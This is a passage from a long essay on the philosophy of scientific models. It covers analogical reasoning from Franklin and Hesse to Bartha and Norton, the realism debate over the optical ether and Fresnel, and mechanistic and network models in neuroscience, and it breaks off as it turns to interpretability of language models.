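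Hesse's verdict on heat is also too sweeping. If heat travels along a metal bar and does no work, the amount that enters any stretch of the bar equals the amount that leaves it plus the amount that warms it. For this purpose heat behaves like a conserved fluid, and the equations of conduction are still in use. But the analogy wrongly implies that a steam engine passes on to its surroundings all the heat it took from the boiler, when some of that heat has become work. Bartha objects more generally that Hesse judged whether differences were essential without considering which conclusion the analogy was meant to support.

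The demand for observable similarities has problems as well. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley considered a hollow charged sphere, which has no electrical influence on things inside it. Newton had proved that a hollow shell of matter exerts no gravity on things inside it if gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Two matching narrow cones that extend in opposite directions from any point inside each meet a patch of the shell. If one patch is twice as far away as the other, it has four times the area, but each part of it pulls a quarter as strongly, so the two pulls cancel. Priestley correctly suggested that electrical force follows the same law. Norton objects that Hesse's condition undervalues the analogy between gravity and electricity, which is fertile but formal.

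### Why counting similarities fails

John Stuart Mill had a simpler rule. He thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, and we know most of what there is to know about both, the probability that they agree in some further property is 0.9. Franklin listed twelve agreements and no disagreements, so under this rule the probability that he was right about points was 1. But the count depends on how he divided the list. "Giving light" and "colour of the light" could be one item, and tearing bodies, killing animals and melting metals could all be signs of one powerful discharge. Franklin also chose the items himself, while arguing for the likeness. A critic could have listed differences too, since lightning comes from clouds and does not require rubbing glass.

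Peter Achinstein's example of swans and line segments shows that some similarities should not count at all as support for an analogy's conclusion. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical form as the relation "is congruent with", meaning "has the same length as", among line segments. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan matches a second, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. The same is true of congruent segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, so by analogy segments of the same length should too, which is absurd. The shared logical form gives this conclusion no support because it has nothing to do with why swans gather.

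A closer analogy can even give less support. Biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, because it is colder now. But cold hinders life, so the earlier, warmer Mars was probably a better place for it, even though it was less like Antarctica.

### Bartha's two requirements

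Bartha concluded that a critic should first examine how the source's features are connected, and only then compare the source with the target. His 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning* set two requirements. The first, prior association, is that the source has a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over. This connection can be a causal link, a statistical correlation, a mathematical proof, an explanation or a function. The second, potential for generalisation, is that there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection holds in the target.

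Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, turned these requirements into a test. A scientist lists the critical factors, which are the features essential to the connection in the source. At least one of them must have a known counterpart in the target, and none may be known to lack one. If the analogy passes, its conclusion is worth pursuing, but the test does not give that conclusion a probability.

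Franklin's argument passes this test. In the laboratory, the twelve features correlate strongly with attraction to points. Lightning has all twelve, and Franklin knew of no difference that would break the correlation. The argument from swans to line segments fails because swans flock for reasons that have to do with being animals, and line segments have nothing corresponding to those reasons. The test also separates good and bad uses of the heat analogy. Conservation is a critical factor in both uses, but heat is conserved in the metal bar and not in the steam engine.

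Bartha also tried to justify the test by weakening van Fraassen's principle that problems which are essentially the same must have essentially the same solution. In Bartha's version, if two problems might be essentially the same, they might have the same solution. This is modest enough to be believable, but Bartha concedes that it may support too many analogies. A scientist who knows very little about the target will find few critical differences because she has not looked for them.

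### Norton's local facts

Norton doubts that any such scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks that whenever a philosopher adds a condition to deal with one counterexample, another will turn up. In his view, a particular fact that covers both systems justifies an inference from source to target. He calls this the fact of analogy.

His simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon. Galileo saw bright points in the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and watched them grow until the edge reached them. Sunlight strikes mountain tops on Earth in the same way at dawn. Galileo's inference depends on light travelling in straight lines and casting shadows on both bodies, so the Earth is only a convenient illustration, and a head turning in lamplight would have served as well.

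Galileo used the same fact to calculate the height of the mountains. Some peaks caught the light at a twentieth of the Moon's diameter from the edge. If the diameter is 2,000 miles, the ray that grazes the edge travels 100 miles to the peak. The edge is 1,000 miles from the Moon's centre, and the ray meets that radius at a right angle, so the peak is √(1,000² + 100²), or about 1,005 miles, from the centre. The peak is therefore about 5 miles high. Galileo gave the height as more than four miles.

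The picture of an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid shows how Norton would judge a pictorial model. Molecules at the surface of a drop have neighbours on one side only, so a drop has extra energy in proportion to its surface area. In the 1930s physicists assumed that a nucleus does too. If a nucleus contains A particles and its volume is proportional to A, its radius is proportional to A^(1/3) and its surface area to A^(2/3). The surface energy holds it together, while the repulsion between its Z protons, whose energy is proportional to Z²/A^(1/3), pushes it apart. Dividing the repulsion by the surface energy gives

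Z²/A,

so a nucleus with a high value of this ratio should split easily. The full calculation puts the limit of stability at about 42. Uranium-238, with 92 protons, has 92²/238, or 35.6, which is close enough to the limit to explain why it is prone to fission.

The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the similarities and differences between a nucleus and a liquid drop in their textbook. For example, the particles in a nucleus obey quantum mechanics, while the molecules in a drop follow classical paths. They suspected that the analogy was "only very superficial". They compared the model's consequences with measurements instead of weighing the similarities against the differences. The model reproduced the limit for fission well, but spaced the energy levels of nuclei too far apart. Norton takes this as the right way to find out how far an analogy holds. It is good advice for scientists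 who can make the measurements, but it doesn't help them decide what to expect beforehand.

### Bartha's reply

For Franklin, the fact of analogy would be that lightning is a discharge of the same electricity that people make in laboratories. He could have inferred from this what points do to lightning, within limits set by differences of scale, but he did not yet know it, and establishing it was one purpose of the experiment. Bartha's main objection to Norton is that the fact covering both systems is often what a scientist hopes to reach by using the analogy, so she can't start from it.

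Bartha's clearest examples come from mathematics, though Norton applies his own theory only to empirical science. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. If two neighbouring sides add up to c, and one of them is x, the area is x(c − x), which is largest when x is c/2. By analogy, the cube should have the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. A mathematician can see that this is plausible by checking that the proof about rectangles uses a formula for area, a fixed perimeter and a method for finding a maximum, all of which have counterparts for boxes. She doesn't need the fact of analogy, which here would be a theorem that covers every number of dimensions.

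Another example is George Stoney's 1871 suggestion that hydrogen gives off light of particular frequencies as a violin string gives off notes, whose frequencies are whole-number multiples of the lowest one. He found that three of hydrogen's visible lines have frequencies in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32. This excellent agreement is an accident of arithmetic. In the formula Balmer later found for hydrogen, the frequencies are proportional to 1/4 − 1/n². For n = 3, 4 and 6 this gives 20/144, 27/144 and 32/144, but for n = 5 it gives 30.24/144, which does not fit the pattern. Bartha holds that Stoney's hypothesis was plausible until evidence showed that the lines do not fit whole-number ratios in general.

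Norton (2021), in *Author's responses*, agreed with much of this but not with the verdict on Stoney. He said he was asking what makes an inference good, not how scientists find good ones. On his account, the inference is warranted if a fact of analogy covers both systems, even if the scientist can't state that fact. Without such a fact, it is a fallacy, and Stoney's was fallacious because atoms do not produce light the way strings produce notes.

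By this standard Franklin reasoned well and Stoney badly, although neither could have known it at the time. This use of "good inference" is defensible, since a conclusion that follows from a false assumption has no real support. But someone choosing which hypothesis to test can't use a standard that depends on the result. Bartha's test can guide that choice, and Norton's theory shows how to improve on it by learning more about the target.

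### Whether a known analogy can raise a probability

Hesse hoped to show that an analogy can make a hypothesis more probable, not just worth investigating. Keynes had tried to prove this, but Hesse pointed out that in his system an analogy gives no support once the source and target are known to differ significantly, as nearly all do. In *The Structure of Scientific Inference* (1974) she added a "clustering postulate", which builds a bias towards generalisation into a reasoner's degrees of belief. If we expect things that are alike in some ways to be alike in others, a material analogy can confirm a hypothesis, in the sense of raising its probability.

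Bartha objects that the postulate concerns only the form of the statements, so it does not distinguish good analogies from worthless ones. He also sees a difficulty in the idea of confirmation itself. Let H be the hypothesis that points attract lightning, E the evidence that lightning and laboratory electricity agree in twelve respects, and K everything Franklin already knew. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

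Pr(H given E and K) = Pr(H given K) × Pr(E given H and K) ÷ Pr(E given K).

When Franklin argued from his list, he already knew what was on it, so E was part of K. The probability of E given K was therefore 1, whether or not H was true. If he thought H had a probability of 0.3, the theorem gives

0.3 × 1 ÷ 1 = 0.3,

and the analogy has changed nothing.

A defender of Hesse could answer that the list would be evidence to someone who had not seen it. Suppose this person starts with a probability of 0.05 for H, and gives the twelve agreements a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false. The probability of E is then 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.125, and learning E raises the probability of H to 0.03 ÷ 0.125, or 0.24. So the similarities can support H, but a person can count them as evidence only once. If Franklin followed a rule of raising his confidence again each time he thought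 about the list, without learning anything new, then by van Fraassen's argument he would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

Wesley Salmon suggested that scientists use analogies mainly to set a hypothesis's starting probability. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* quotes him describing these probabilities as rough estimates of how often hypotheses of a certain kind succeed. They can greatly affect how probable a hypothesis is after a test. Suppose that sparks from a rod in a storm have a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false. Seeing the sparks then raises a starting probability of 0.3 to about 0.77, but a starting probability of 0.01 only to about 0.07. Without the analogy, Franklin might have remained sceptical even after a successful experiment.

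Carnap also confined analogy to the starting point, where its influence fades. In his system, if s_j out of s observed things have a property, the probability that the next one has it is

(s_j + λγ) ÷ (s + λ),

where γ is the starting probability and λ is the number of observations it counts for. Suppose an analogy raises γ from 0.2 to 0.6, and λ is 10. After 90 observations, of which 18 show the property, the result is 0.24 with the analogy and 0.20 without it. Pietsch objects that scientists often treat an analogy as reliable evidence in its own right, as when they test a drug on animals. He proposes that such an inference holds if the differences between source and target are causally irrelevant to the prediction. This explains why an experiment on a few mice can be informative about people, but a researcher rarely knows beforehand that every difference between mice and people is irrelevant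 to a new drug.

### Black holes in the laboratory

The objection about known analogies does not apply to an experiment on the source, because the experiment yields new evidence. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint radiation. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. This is far colder than the background radiation that fills space, so astronomers have no prospect of detecting the black hole's own radiation.

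In 1981 William Unruh described a fluid substitute for a black hole. If a fluid speeds up until it flows faster than sound travels in it, sound from beyond that point can't get back upstream, just as light can't escape from a black hole. The equations for sound in this "dumb hole" have the same form as those for light near a black hole, and Hawking's reasoning implies that it should give off sound. Physicists have since built several dumb holes. In 2019 Jeff Steinhauer's group in Israel reported that one made of very cold rubidium atoms gave off sound with the range of energies that Hawking's theory predicts, at a temperature of about 0.35 billionths of a degree.

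Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that results like this can confirm that real black holes radiate. They added assumptions to the shared equations, chiefly that the effect does not depend on what the fluid or space is like at the smallest scale. If someone gives this assumption a probability of 0.5, and the laboratory result has a probability of 0.9 when the assumption is true and 0.3 when it is false, the result raises the assumption's probability to 0.75. If black holes radiate with a probability of 0.8 when the assumption is true and 0.2 when it is false, the result also raises the overall probability that they radiate from 0.5 to 0.65.

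Karen Crowther and her colleagues replied that this is circular. No one knows whether the equations behind Hawking's prediction describe black holes, and the experiment supports the prediction only if they do. To include this objection in the calculation, suppose that the equations describe black holes with probability q, and that if they don't, the laboratory result has no bearing on whether black holes radiate. The result then raises the probability that black holes radiate by only 0.15q, which is 0.15 if q is 1 but 0.015 if q is 0.1. Experiments on rubidium can test whether the equations describe rubidium, but they don't change q. A defender can fairly say that even a small rise is confirmation, but its size depends on a judgement about black holes that has to be made on other grounds.

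Drug researchers are in a better position, because they know a good deal about both source and target. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had previously done. He guessed that it might share morphine's other effects. Tests on several kinds of animal and then on people showed that it relieves pain, whereas no one can test the conclusion about black holes in this way.

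### Analogies that give scientists something to do

An analogy can also help scientists work on a problem, whether or not it makes any hypothesis more probable. Ratti and Zuchowski call such analogies generative and propose one between approving drugs and checking machine-learning systems. Doctors often can't explain how a drug works, but clinical trials can still show that it does. Developers might therefore adapt trial methods to machine-learning systems whose workings are equally obscure.

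An analogy's fruitfulness is hard to judge from the historical record because scientists usually drop unproductive work without writing about it. This makes generative analogies look more reliable than they are. Ratti and Zuchowski found few documented failures and think historians remember Kelvin's vortex atom mainly because its supporters were famous.

Their main success is the genetic code. In 1953 biologists had several hypotheses about how cells make proteins, but none gave a systematic role to the units of DNA. After James Watson and Francis Crick published their model of DNA that year, the physicist George Gamow proposed treating the problem as translation. DNA has an alphabet of four letters, its chemical bases, and proteins have an alphabet of twenty, the amino acids. Four letters make only 16 two-letter words, too few for twenty amino acids, but they make 64 three-letter words.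 Because the analogy was between two problems, scientists could borrow methods as well as ideas. They used techniques from code-breaking and information theory, and tested possible codes on computers.

The most elegant of these codes was wrong. In 1957 Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel asked how a cell could read three-letter words without marks between them. They excluded the four words that repeat one letter, such as AAA, because a run of As looks the same wherever the cell starts reading. The other 60 words fall into groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, and a code without marks can use at most one word from each group. That leaves 20 words, one for each amino acid. But in 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei made an artificial chain of RNA, the molecule that carries DNA's message, out of a single repeated letter. Cell extracts used it to make a chain of one amino acid,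 so a word that the 1957 scheme excluded did code for an amino acid. The experiment gave biologists a way to work out the real code, which does use three-letter words.

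## Whether predictive success shows that the picture is right, 1980 to the present

One experiment refuted the elegant code of 1957, but it is harder to know what to conclude when a picture passes its tests. A gas might have the pressure that the billiard-ball picture predicts because it consists of small moving bodies, or because some different arrangement has the same effects.

### Empirical adequacy

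In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things and events is true. Even this is a bold belief, because it covers events that nobody has observed and events still to come.

Van Fraassen counted a thing as observable if a person in the right place could perceive it without instruments. Jupiter's moons are observable because an astronaut could fly close enough to see them. A charged particle in a cloud chamber is not observable, because people see only the line of droplets it leaves in the detector's vapour.

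One of his examples comes from Newton, who believed that the centre of the solar system is at rest in absolute space. Suppose that theory A contains Newton's laws and this belief, while theory B contains the same laws but says that the centre moves steadily at 10 kilometres per second. All the bodies share the extra motion, so the two theories imply the same observations. By Bayes' theorem, for any evidence E,

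Pr(A given E) ÷ Pr(B given E) = [Pr(A) ÷ Pr(B)] × [Pr(E given A) ÷ Pr(E given B)].

The last fraction is always 1, so no observation can change how probable A is compared with B.

Scientists often prefer the theory that explains more. Van Fraassen argued that explanatory power is a practical virtue, which gives people a reason to use a theory but no extra reason to think it true. His reason was that an explanation answers a question, and a good answer depends on what the person wants to know. For example, someone who asks why the pressure in a tank is high may want to know why it is higher than yesterday, and the answer might be that someone heated the tank. If they want to know why it is higher than in the tank next door, the answer might be that this tank holds more gas.

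Ian Hacking objected to limiting belief to what the naked eye can see. Technicians can draw a grid with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically until it is invisible, and make a metal copy. Microscopes that work on different physical principles then all show the same grid and letters. Hacking thought it absurd to doubt that the tiny grid is there, since people made it to have that shape. Van Fraassen answered that this argument assumes the shrinking worked. But the microscopes' agreement still needs some explanation, and the obvious one is that they all show a real grid.

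### Success without truth

Realists extend that thought to science as a whole. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Van Fraassen instead explained success by selection: scientists discard theories that fail, so the survivors fit the observations, just as the mice alive today are the ones that ran from cats. Selection explains why current theories agree with past tests, but not why a particular theory should correctly predict something nobody had checked.

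Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, compared the realists' claim with the history of science. He called a theory successful if it had explained a wide range of things and led to confirmed predictions, and then asked whether its central terms referred to anything real. He judged this by Putnam's own generous standard, under which Bohr's "electron" refers even though Bohr was wrong about much of what electrons do, while "ether" refers to nothing.

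Laudan found that some theories failed even though the things they described exist. Eighteenth-century chemists had a theory of atoms, but it worked so badly that most of them abandoned it, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents did poorly for about thirty years. Laudan also found many theories that succeeded although the things they described do not exist. Psillos's *Resisting the pessimistic induction* reproduces a list of thirteen from Laudan, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston, heat as a fluid, and the ethers of optics and electromagnetism. If so many successful pictures turned out false, success is a poor reason to believe the current ones.

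C. L. Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg suggested in response, in *In defense of convergent realism* (1982), that a realist could understand reference loosely enough for such terms to refer. "Ether", for example, could refer to the electromagnetic field, which does much of what physicists wanted the ether to do. Laudan replied that this made reference too easy. If sharing an explanatory role were enough, Aristotle's "natural place" and Newton's "gravity" might refer to the same thing, since both explain why stones fall.

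Psillos first shortens the list by counting a theory as successful only if it correctly predicted something its makers had not used to build it, and by leaving out theories from fields that had not yet agreed on basic principles. This removes the four humours of ancient medicine and, he thinks, the crystalline spheres, but heat as a fluid and the optical ether remain. He argues that the success of these remaining theories supports only the parts that produced it. If later theories kept those parts, the old theories were right about what their success gave reason to believe.

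### The optical ether

In a later chapter of his 1999 book *Scientific Realism*, Psillos applied this reply to the ether. A medium needs some stiffness to carry transverse waves such as light, so the ether seemed to be an elastic solid. In 1838 the English mathematician George Green worked out how a solid ether would reflect light. An ordinary solid also carries waves of compression, which nobody had seen in light, so Green assumed that his ether was almost impossible to compress. His results were right for light vibrating in one direction but wrong for light vibrating at right angles to that direction. George Stokes, who wondered how planets could move through a solid, compared the ether to a thin jelly that quivers when struck but gives way to slow movements.

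Psillos holds that physicists used these models to explore what the ether might be like, and did not treat them as established. The successful theory of light needed only more general claims, for example that light takes time to travel and that something between the source and the eye stores its energy. He also thinks "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, since the field stores that energy.

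Fresnel's calculation of how much light glass reflects shows how far this works. Light in air reaches the glass at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside at an angle r. Take light that vibrates parallel to the surface. Let the incoming wave have a height of 1, the reflected wave R and the wave in the glass T. Fresnel assumed that:

- The ether on both sides of the surface moves together, so 1 + R = T.
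- No energy disappears. The energy that a wave carries through each patch of the surface per second is proportional to the ether's density, the wave's speed, the square of its height and the cosine of its angle.
- The ether is equally stiff in air and glass, so its density varies as one over the square of the wave's speed.

By the third assumption, density times speed varies as one over the speed. The speeds in air and glass are in the ratio sin i to sin r, so the energy balance is

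(1 − R²) cos i / sin i = T² cos r / sin r.

Dividing the left side by 1 + R and the right side by T, which are equal, gives

(1 − R) cos i / sin i = (1 + R) cos r / sin r,

and therefore

R = −sin(i − r)/sin(i + r).

For ordinary glass and an angle of 56.3 degrees, R² is 0.148, so the glass reflects about 15 per cent of this light. Physicists still use the formula. In Maxwell's theory, the electric field along the surface is the same on both sides, energy is again conserved, and a constant that describes the material's electrical response replaces density. Each step has a modern counterpart that doesn't require a jelly, so this case supports Psillos.

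Another of Fresnel's successes is harder for him. In 1818 Fresnel considered how a moving transparent body affects light. For water, with refractive index n, he took the ether inside to be n² times as dense as outside, and supposed that moving water carries along only the surplus. The light should then gain a fraction

(n² − 1)/n² = 1 − 1/n²

of the water's speed, or about 0.44. In 1851 Fizeau sent light both ways through water flowing at about 7 metres per second and watched the bands where the beams met. They shifted by about 0.23 of the distance between bands. Fresnel's fraction gives a shift of about 0.20, and water that carried all of its ether along would have given about 0.46.

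No surplus ether exists, and in relativity the same fraction follows from the rule for adding speeds. Psillos could answer that Fresnel designed his fraction to explain why Arago found that the Earth's motion did not affect the bending of starlight, and that the fraction can be derived from Arago's finding without any surplus ether. But a physicist in 1851 would reasonably have taken Fizeau's result as evidence for Fresnel's ether.

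Stanford (2003) turns this into a general objection. Realists identify the parts of an old theory that produced its success by checking which parts current science has kept, and then point out that those parts survived. Their method guarantees this result, and it cannot help with a current picture because nobody knows what its successor will keep. Maxwell himself wrote that there could be no doubt that a material substance fills the space between the planets, so he would have counted the ether among the parts that deserved belief.

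One way to sort the parts of a picture without hindsight is to remove an assumption and check whether the prediction still follows, as Maxwell did when he dropped his vortices and kept the wave speed. This identifies the parts that the prediction doesn't need. The remaining parts may still be false, since someone may later derive the same result from different assumptions.

### Parts that match the mechanism

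Scientists can sometimes check whether the parts of a picture exist in the system it represents. In 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued that a model must match its target in this way to explain it. As Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) summarise the requirement in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, at least some of a model's variables must correspond to parts or activities of the real mechanism, and the relations between those variables must correspond to causal relations. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted where the planets would appear, but it fails this requirement because nothing physical corresponds to its circles.

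Craver's main example is the nerve impulse. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. The flow of potassium out of the fibre starts slowly and then speeds up. Hodgkin and Huxley reproduced this by imagining that potassium can pass only where four particles are all in the right position. If each is in position with probability n, all four are with probability n⁴. As n rises from 0.3 to 0.7, n⁴ rises about thirtyfold, from roughly 0.008 to 0.24. Their equations gave the pulse a speed of 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2.

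Hodgkin and Huxley warned that this agreement was not evidence for the particles, and Craver agrees that their equations did not show what the mechanism was. Biologists later found that potassium passes through a protein made of four similar units, each with a part that moves when the voltage changes. The evidence for the four units came from studying the protein, not from the fourth power in the equations. Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen that power because it was simpler, although they noted that a fifth or sixth would fit somewhat better.

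Few models match their targets part by part, so Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins have proposed a looser test for artificial neural networks used as models of the brain. The network must take the same kind of input as the brain, do the same task and make similar mistakes. Its inner activity must also map onto brain activity as one animal's brain activity maps onto another's. They think some networks trained to recognise objects pass this test. The early layers of these networks best predict activity in the first visual area of the cortex, and the later layers best predict activity further along the visual pathway.

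Suzuki and Sugawara argue that language models do not yet pass this test. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues had used such models to predict brain activity in people processing sentences, but even untrained models had some success. When Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed some of the data, they found that sentence length and the position of each word accounted for much of that success. A model can therefore predict brain activity without working as the brain does.

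Such a model may still show how something could happen. Thomas Schelling put two kinds of counter on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Even when the required share was only about a third, the grid became segregated. The model showed that segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, but not why any actual city is segregated.

### Explanatory fictions

Alisa Bokulich argues that a picture can explain a phenomenon without matching its mechanism. Her main example uses orbits like those in Bohr's atom. When an atom with a highly excited electron is in a strong magnetic field, its absorption spectrum has regular ripples. Physicists account for these by calculating classical paths on which an electron would leave the nucleus and return to it. A path that takes a time T produces ripples spaced h/T apart in energy.

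In a magnetic field of 6 teslas, a free electron completes a circle in about 6 trillionths of a second. An electron following one particular path in the atom takes two thirds as long, or 4 trillionths, so the ripples this path produces in the spectrum should be about a thousandth of an electronvolt apart, which matches the measured spacing. In the 1980s, physicists in Bielefeld found more ripples in the spectrum of hydrogen and matched them to other paths.

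According to quantum mechanics, no electron follows such a path. Bokulich argues that the paths still explain the ripples, because physicists can use them to work out what would change if the field or the energy were different. To exclude convenient falsehoods like Ptolemy's circles, she also requires that an accepted theory show where the fiction can be trusted. Quantum mechanics does this here by showing that part of the electron's wave spreads out along the classical paths and strengthens or weakens the absorption of light when it returns to the nucleus.

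A critic can say that the wave is the real explanation and the paths are a shortcut in the calculation. Bokulich can fairly reply that a physicist who solved Schrödinger's equation on a computer would get the ripples without seeing why they have that spacing. Either way, the paths predict the spectrum very well, but nobody concludes that they exist.

### Intelligibility and purpose

The paths are appealing partly because physicists can reason with them. Henk de Regt thinks scientific understanding requires this ability. In his account, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. The billiard-ball picture meets this standard, since anyone who uses it can tell that squeezing a gas will raise its pressure. Kelvin wanted a mechanical model for everything, but for de Regt what counts as intelligible depends on scientists'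 skills. Christiaan Huygens found the idea of gravity acting across empty space absurd, but later physicists modelled other explanations on it.

Critics answer that people are bad at judging what they understand. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that a sense of understanding often comes from overconfidence and hindsight. In the same year Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments in which people rated how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write out how the devices worked, they lowered their ratings.

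De Regt can reply that his criterion concerns what scientists can do, which others can check, and not how they feel. That answers Trout, but intelligibility is still weak evidence that a picture is true, although it helps scientists use the picture. The picture of heat as a fluid, for example, is easy to reason with but false.

Wendy Parker argued that scientists should ask whether a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose. She said it makes little sense to ask whether evidence confirms the whole model, because everyone knows that parts of it are false. Suppose a climate model makes the Earth one degree too warm every year. It would be a bad guide to how much ice melts at a given date, but it could still be adequate for estimating how much the Earth will warm.

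Judging a model by its adequacy for a purpose changes which evidence counts. If scientists adjusted a model until it matched past temperatures, the match is weak evidence that the model is adequate for predicting future ones. Parker also asks who will use the model and in what circumstances, since a model that takes a month to run can't produce tomorrow's forecast. Purposes can also conflict. In *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, Gessell imagines choosing between a model that explains why people get dementia and one that predicts who will, and says he would choose the predictive model. A doctor planning care might agree, but a chemist looking for a drug would probably want the explanatory one.

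### Artificial networks as models of the brain

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists now face this choice regularly. One of her examples concerns devices that read signals from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and use them to move a cursor or robotic arm. In a method from 1986, each neuron has a preferred direction and fires most when the person intends to move that way. For a movement at an angle θ from that direction, its firing rate is

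b + k cos θ,

where b is its usual rate and k measures how strongly it responds.

Suppose four neurons prefer up, down, left and right, with b at 20 and k at 10 pulses per second. For a movement 30 degrees to the left of straight down, they fire at about 11.3, 28.7, 25 and 15. The device subtracts 20 from each rate and adds the results as arrows along the preferred directions, with negative results pointing the opposite way. The "down" neuron contributes 8.7 downwards, and so does the "up" neuron, because it fires 8.7 below its usual rate. The "left" and "right" neurons each contribute 5 to the left. The total is 17.3 down and 10 left, which is 30 degrees to the left of straight down.

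Anyone can see what will happen if the "left" neuron fires faster. But real neurons only roughly follow the cosine rule, and their preferred directions are not evenly spread. Engineers have since trained artificial networks to connect brain signals with movements. The cursor reaches its targets faster with these networks, but the engineers can't predict, even roughly, how a change in firing will change the movement.

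Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in vision. Simple models, which add up the light that falls on different parts of a cell's field of view, predict responses to dots and bars fairly well but fail on natural scenes. In 2016 Lane McIntosh and colleagues trained a network on recordings from retinal cells, and it predicted the responses much better. A network trained only on responses to random flickering also did fairly well on natural scenes.

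Chirimuuta considers the trade-off permanent. These brain cells compute something complicated, so an accurate model has to be complicated too. Even if someone extracted a network's full equation, it would have too many terms for a person to foresee what it implies. She concludes that scientists often understand the brain through models they know are false, because true ones would be as bewildering as the brain.

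Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that she confuses understanding a model with understanding the thing it models. In their example, five factors determine a quantity. Bob uses a model with two factors and understands it perfectly. Alice uses one with all five, but she forgets the fifth and sometimes mixes up the weights. Suppose each factor is 10 and the correct weights are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the quantity is 27. Bob adds his two factors and gets 20. Alice gets 26 when she remembers the first four weights. Crook and Kästner credit Alice with the better understanding of the quantity, although she understands her model less well than Bob understands his.

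The distinction is sound, but the example doesn't settle the dispute. It shows that Alice predicts better, and Chirimuuta never denied that complicated models predict better. Alice also knows most of the weights in her formula and what they apply to, but the engineers have no such formula for their networks.

Crook and Kästner have a more practical answer, which is to train a network on a task that animals perform, work out how its parts function, and then test whether the brain works the same way. Konstantin Willeke and colleagues took a step in this direction by generating images that made individual neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fire as strongly as possible. They found groups of neurons that responded most to eye-like shapes, fur or grids. Some of the images looked strikingly like those that excite single units in an artificial network, and they suggested using the network to predict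 what else the neurons respond to. If such predictions hold up, the network will have helped people understand the brain, even though nobody fully understands the network itself.

The plan depends on finding something intelligible inside the network, which accurate prediction doesn't guarantee. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a network trained on simulated orbits that could predict how planets move but had not learned the laws governing their motion.

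### Resemblance

Sartori (2025), in *Why We Love Pictures (for the Wrong Reasons)*, argues against the common habit of trusting a picture because it looks like the thing, even when the picture was made with instruments. His example is an image of the black hole M87* that shows an orange ring on a black background. The telescopes recorded radio waves, which nobody can see, and the colours stand for their intensity. Anyone who took the resemblance literally would wrongly conclude that the black hole is a glowing ring.

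Sartori thinks the image deserves trust because of how researchers made it. In April 2017, seven telescopes around the world recorded radio waves from the galaxy's centre on four days. Four teams turned the data into images without talking to one another, using different programs, and all got a ring that was brighter in the south. The researchers also tested the programs on simulated data from objects of other shapes. The programs produced clearly different images for these, so they do not turn everything into a ring.

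The ring is about 40 millionths of an arcsecond across, which at that distance is about 100 billion kilometres. In general relativity, a black hole of mass M that does not spin casts a shadow with a diameter of

2√27 GM/c²,

where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Astronomers had two earlier estimates of the mass. The motion of nearby stars suggested about 6.2 billion Suns, and the motion of gas about 3.5 billion. The shadow should therefore be about 38 or about 21 millionths of an arcsecond across. The ring fits the first figure well.

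A model such as the billiard-ball picture can look as vivid as a photograph, but it has no such history and so lacks the kind of support that a photograph has. According to Sartori, scientists can defend a model's assumptions by deriving them from an accepted theory or from data. If an assumption is entirely new, they can defend it only by pointing to the success of the whole model, for example in predicting, unifying or explaining.

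Sartori admits that experts can disagree about whether an image depends on its target. Seven telescopes capture only a small part of what a dish the size of the Earth would, so many different images fit their data. The programs choose among these images using assumptions, for instance that neighbouring points have similar brightness. In 2022 Makoto Miyoshi and two colleagues reanalysed the data and found no ring. The original researchers rejected the reanalysis, and observations from 2018 again showed a ring of the same size. The image of M87* is mainly a measurement, but researchers have to defend parts of it as they would defend a model.

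An image can also resemble the wrong thing. In 2013 Aneta Stodolna and her colleagues used an electric field to pull electrons out of excited hydrogen atoms and recorded where they landed on a detector. The resulting image showed bright rings around a centre. The rings show where many electrons landed, and the dark gaps between them correspond to places where the wave in Schrödinger's equation is zero. Someone might easily mistake the rings for Bohr's orbits.

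## The pictures used for the inside of neural networks and what they predict

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every number in it, but the numbers alone explain little. A large language model, a network that learns to predict the next word of a text, contains billions of them, and reading them all would not tell anyone why the model answered "Austin" to a particular question. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. They have borrowed words from engineering, physics and brain science to describe these parts.

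### Activations, features and circuits

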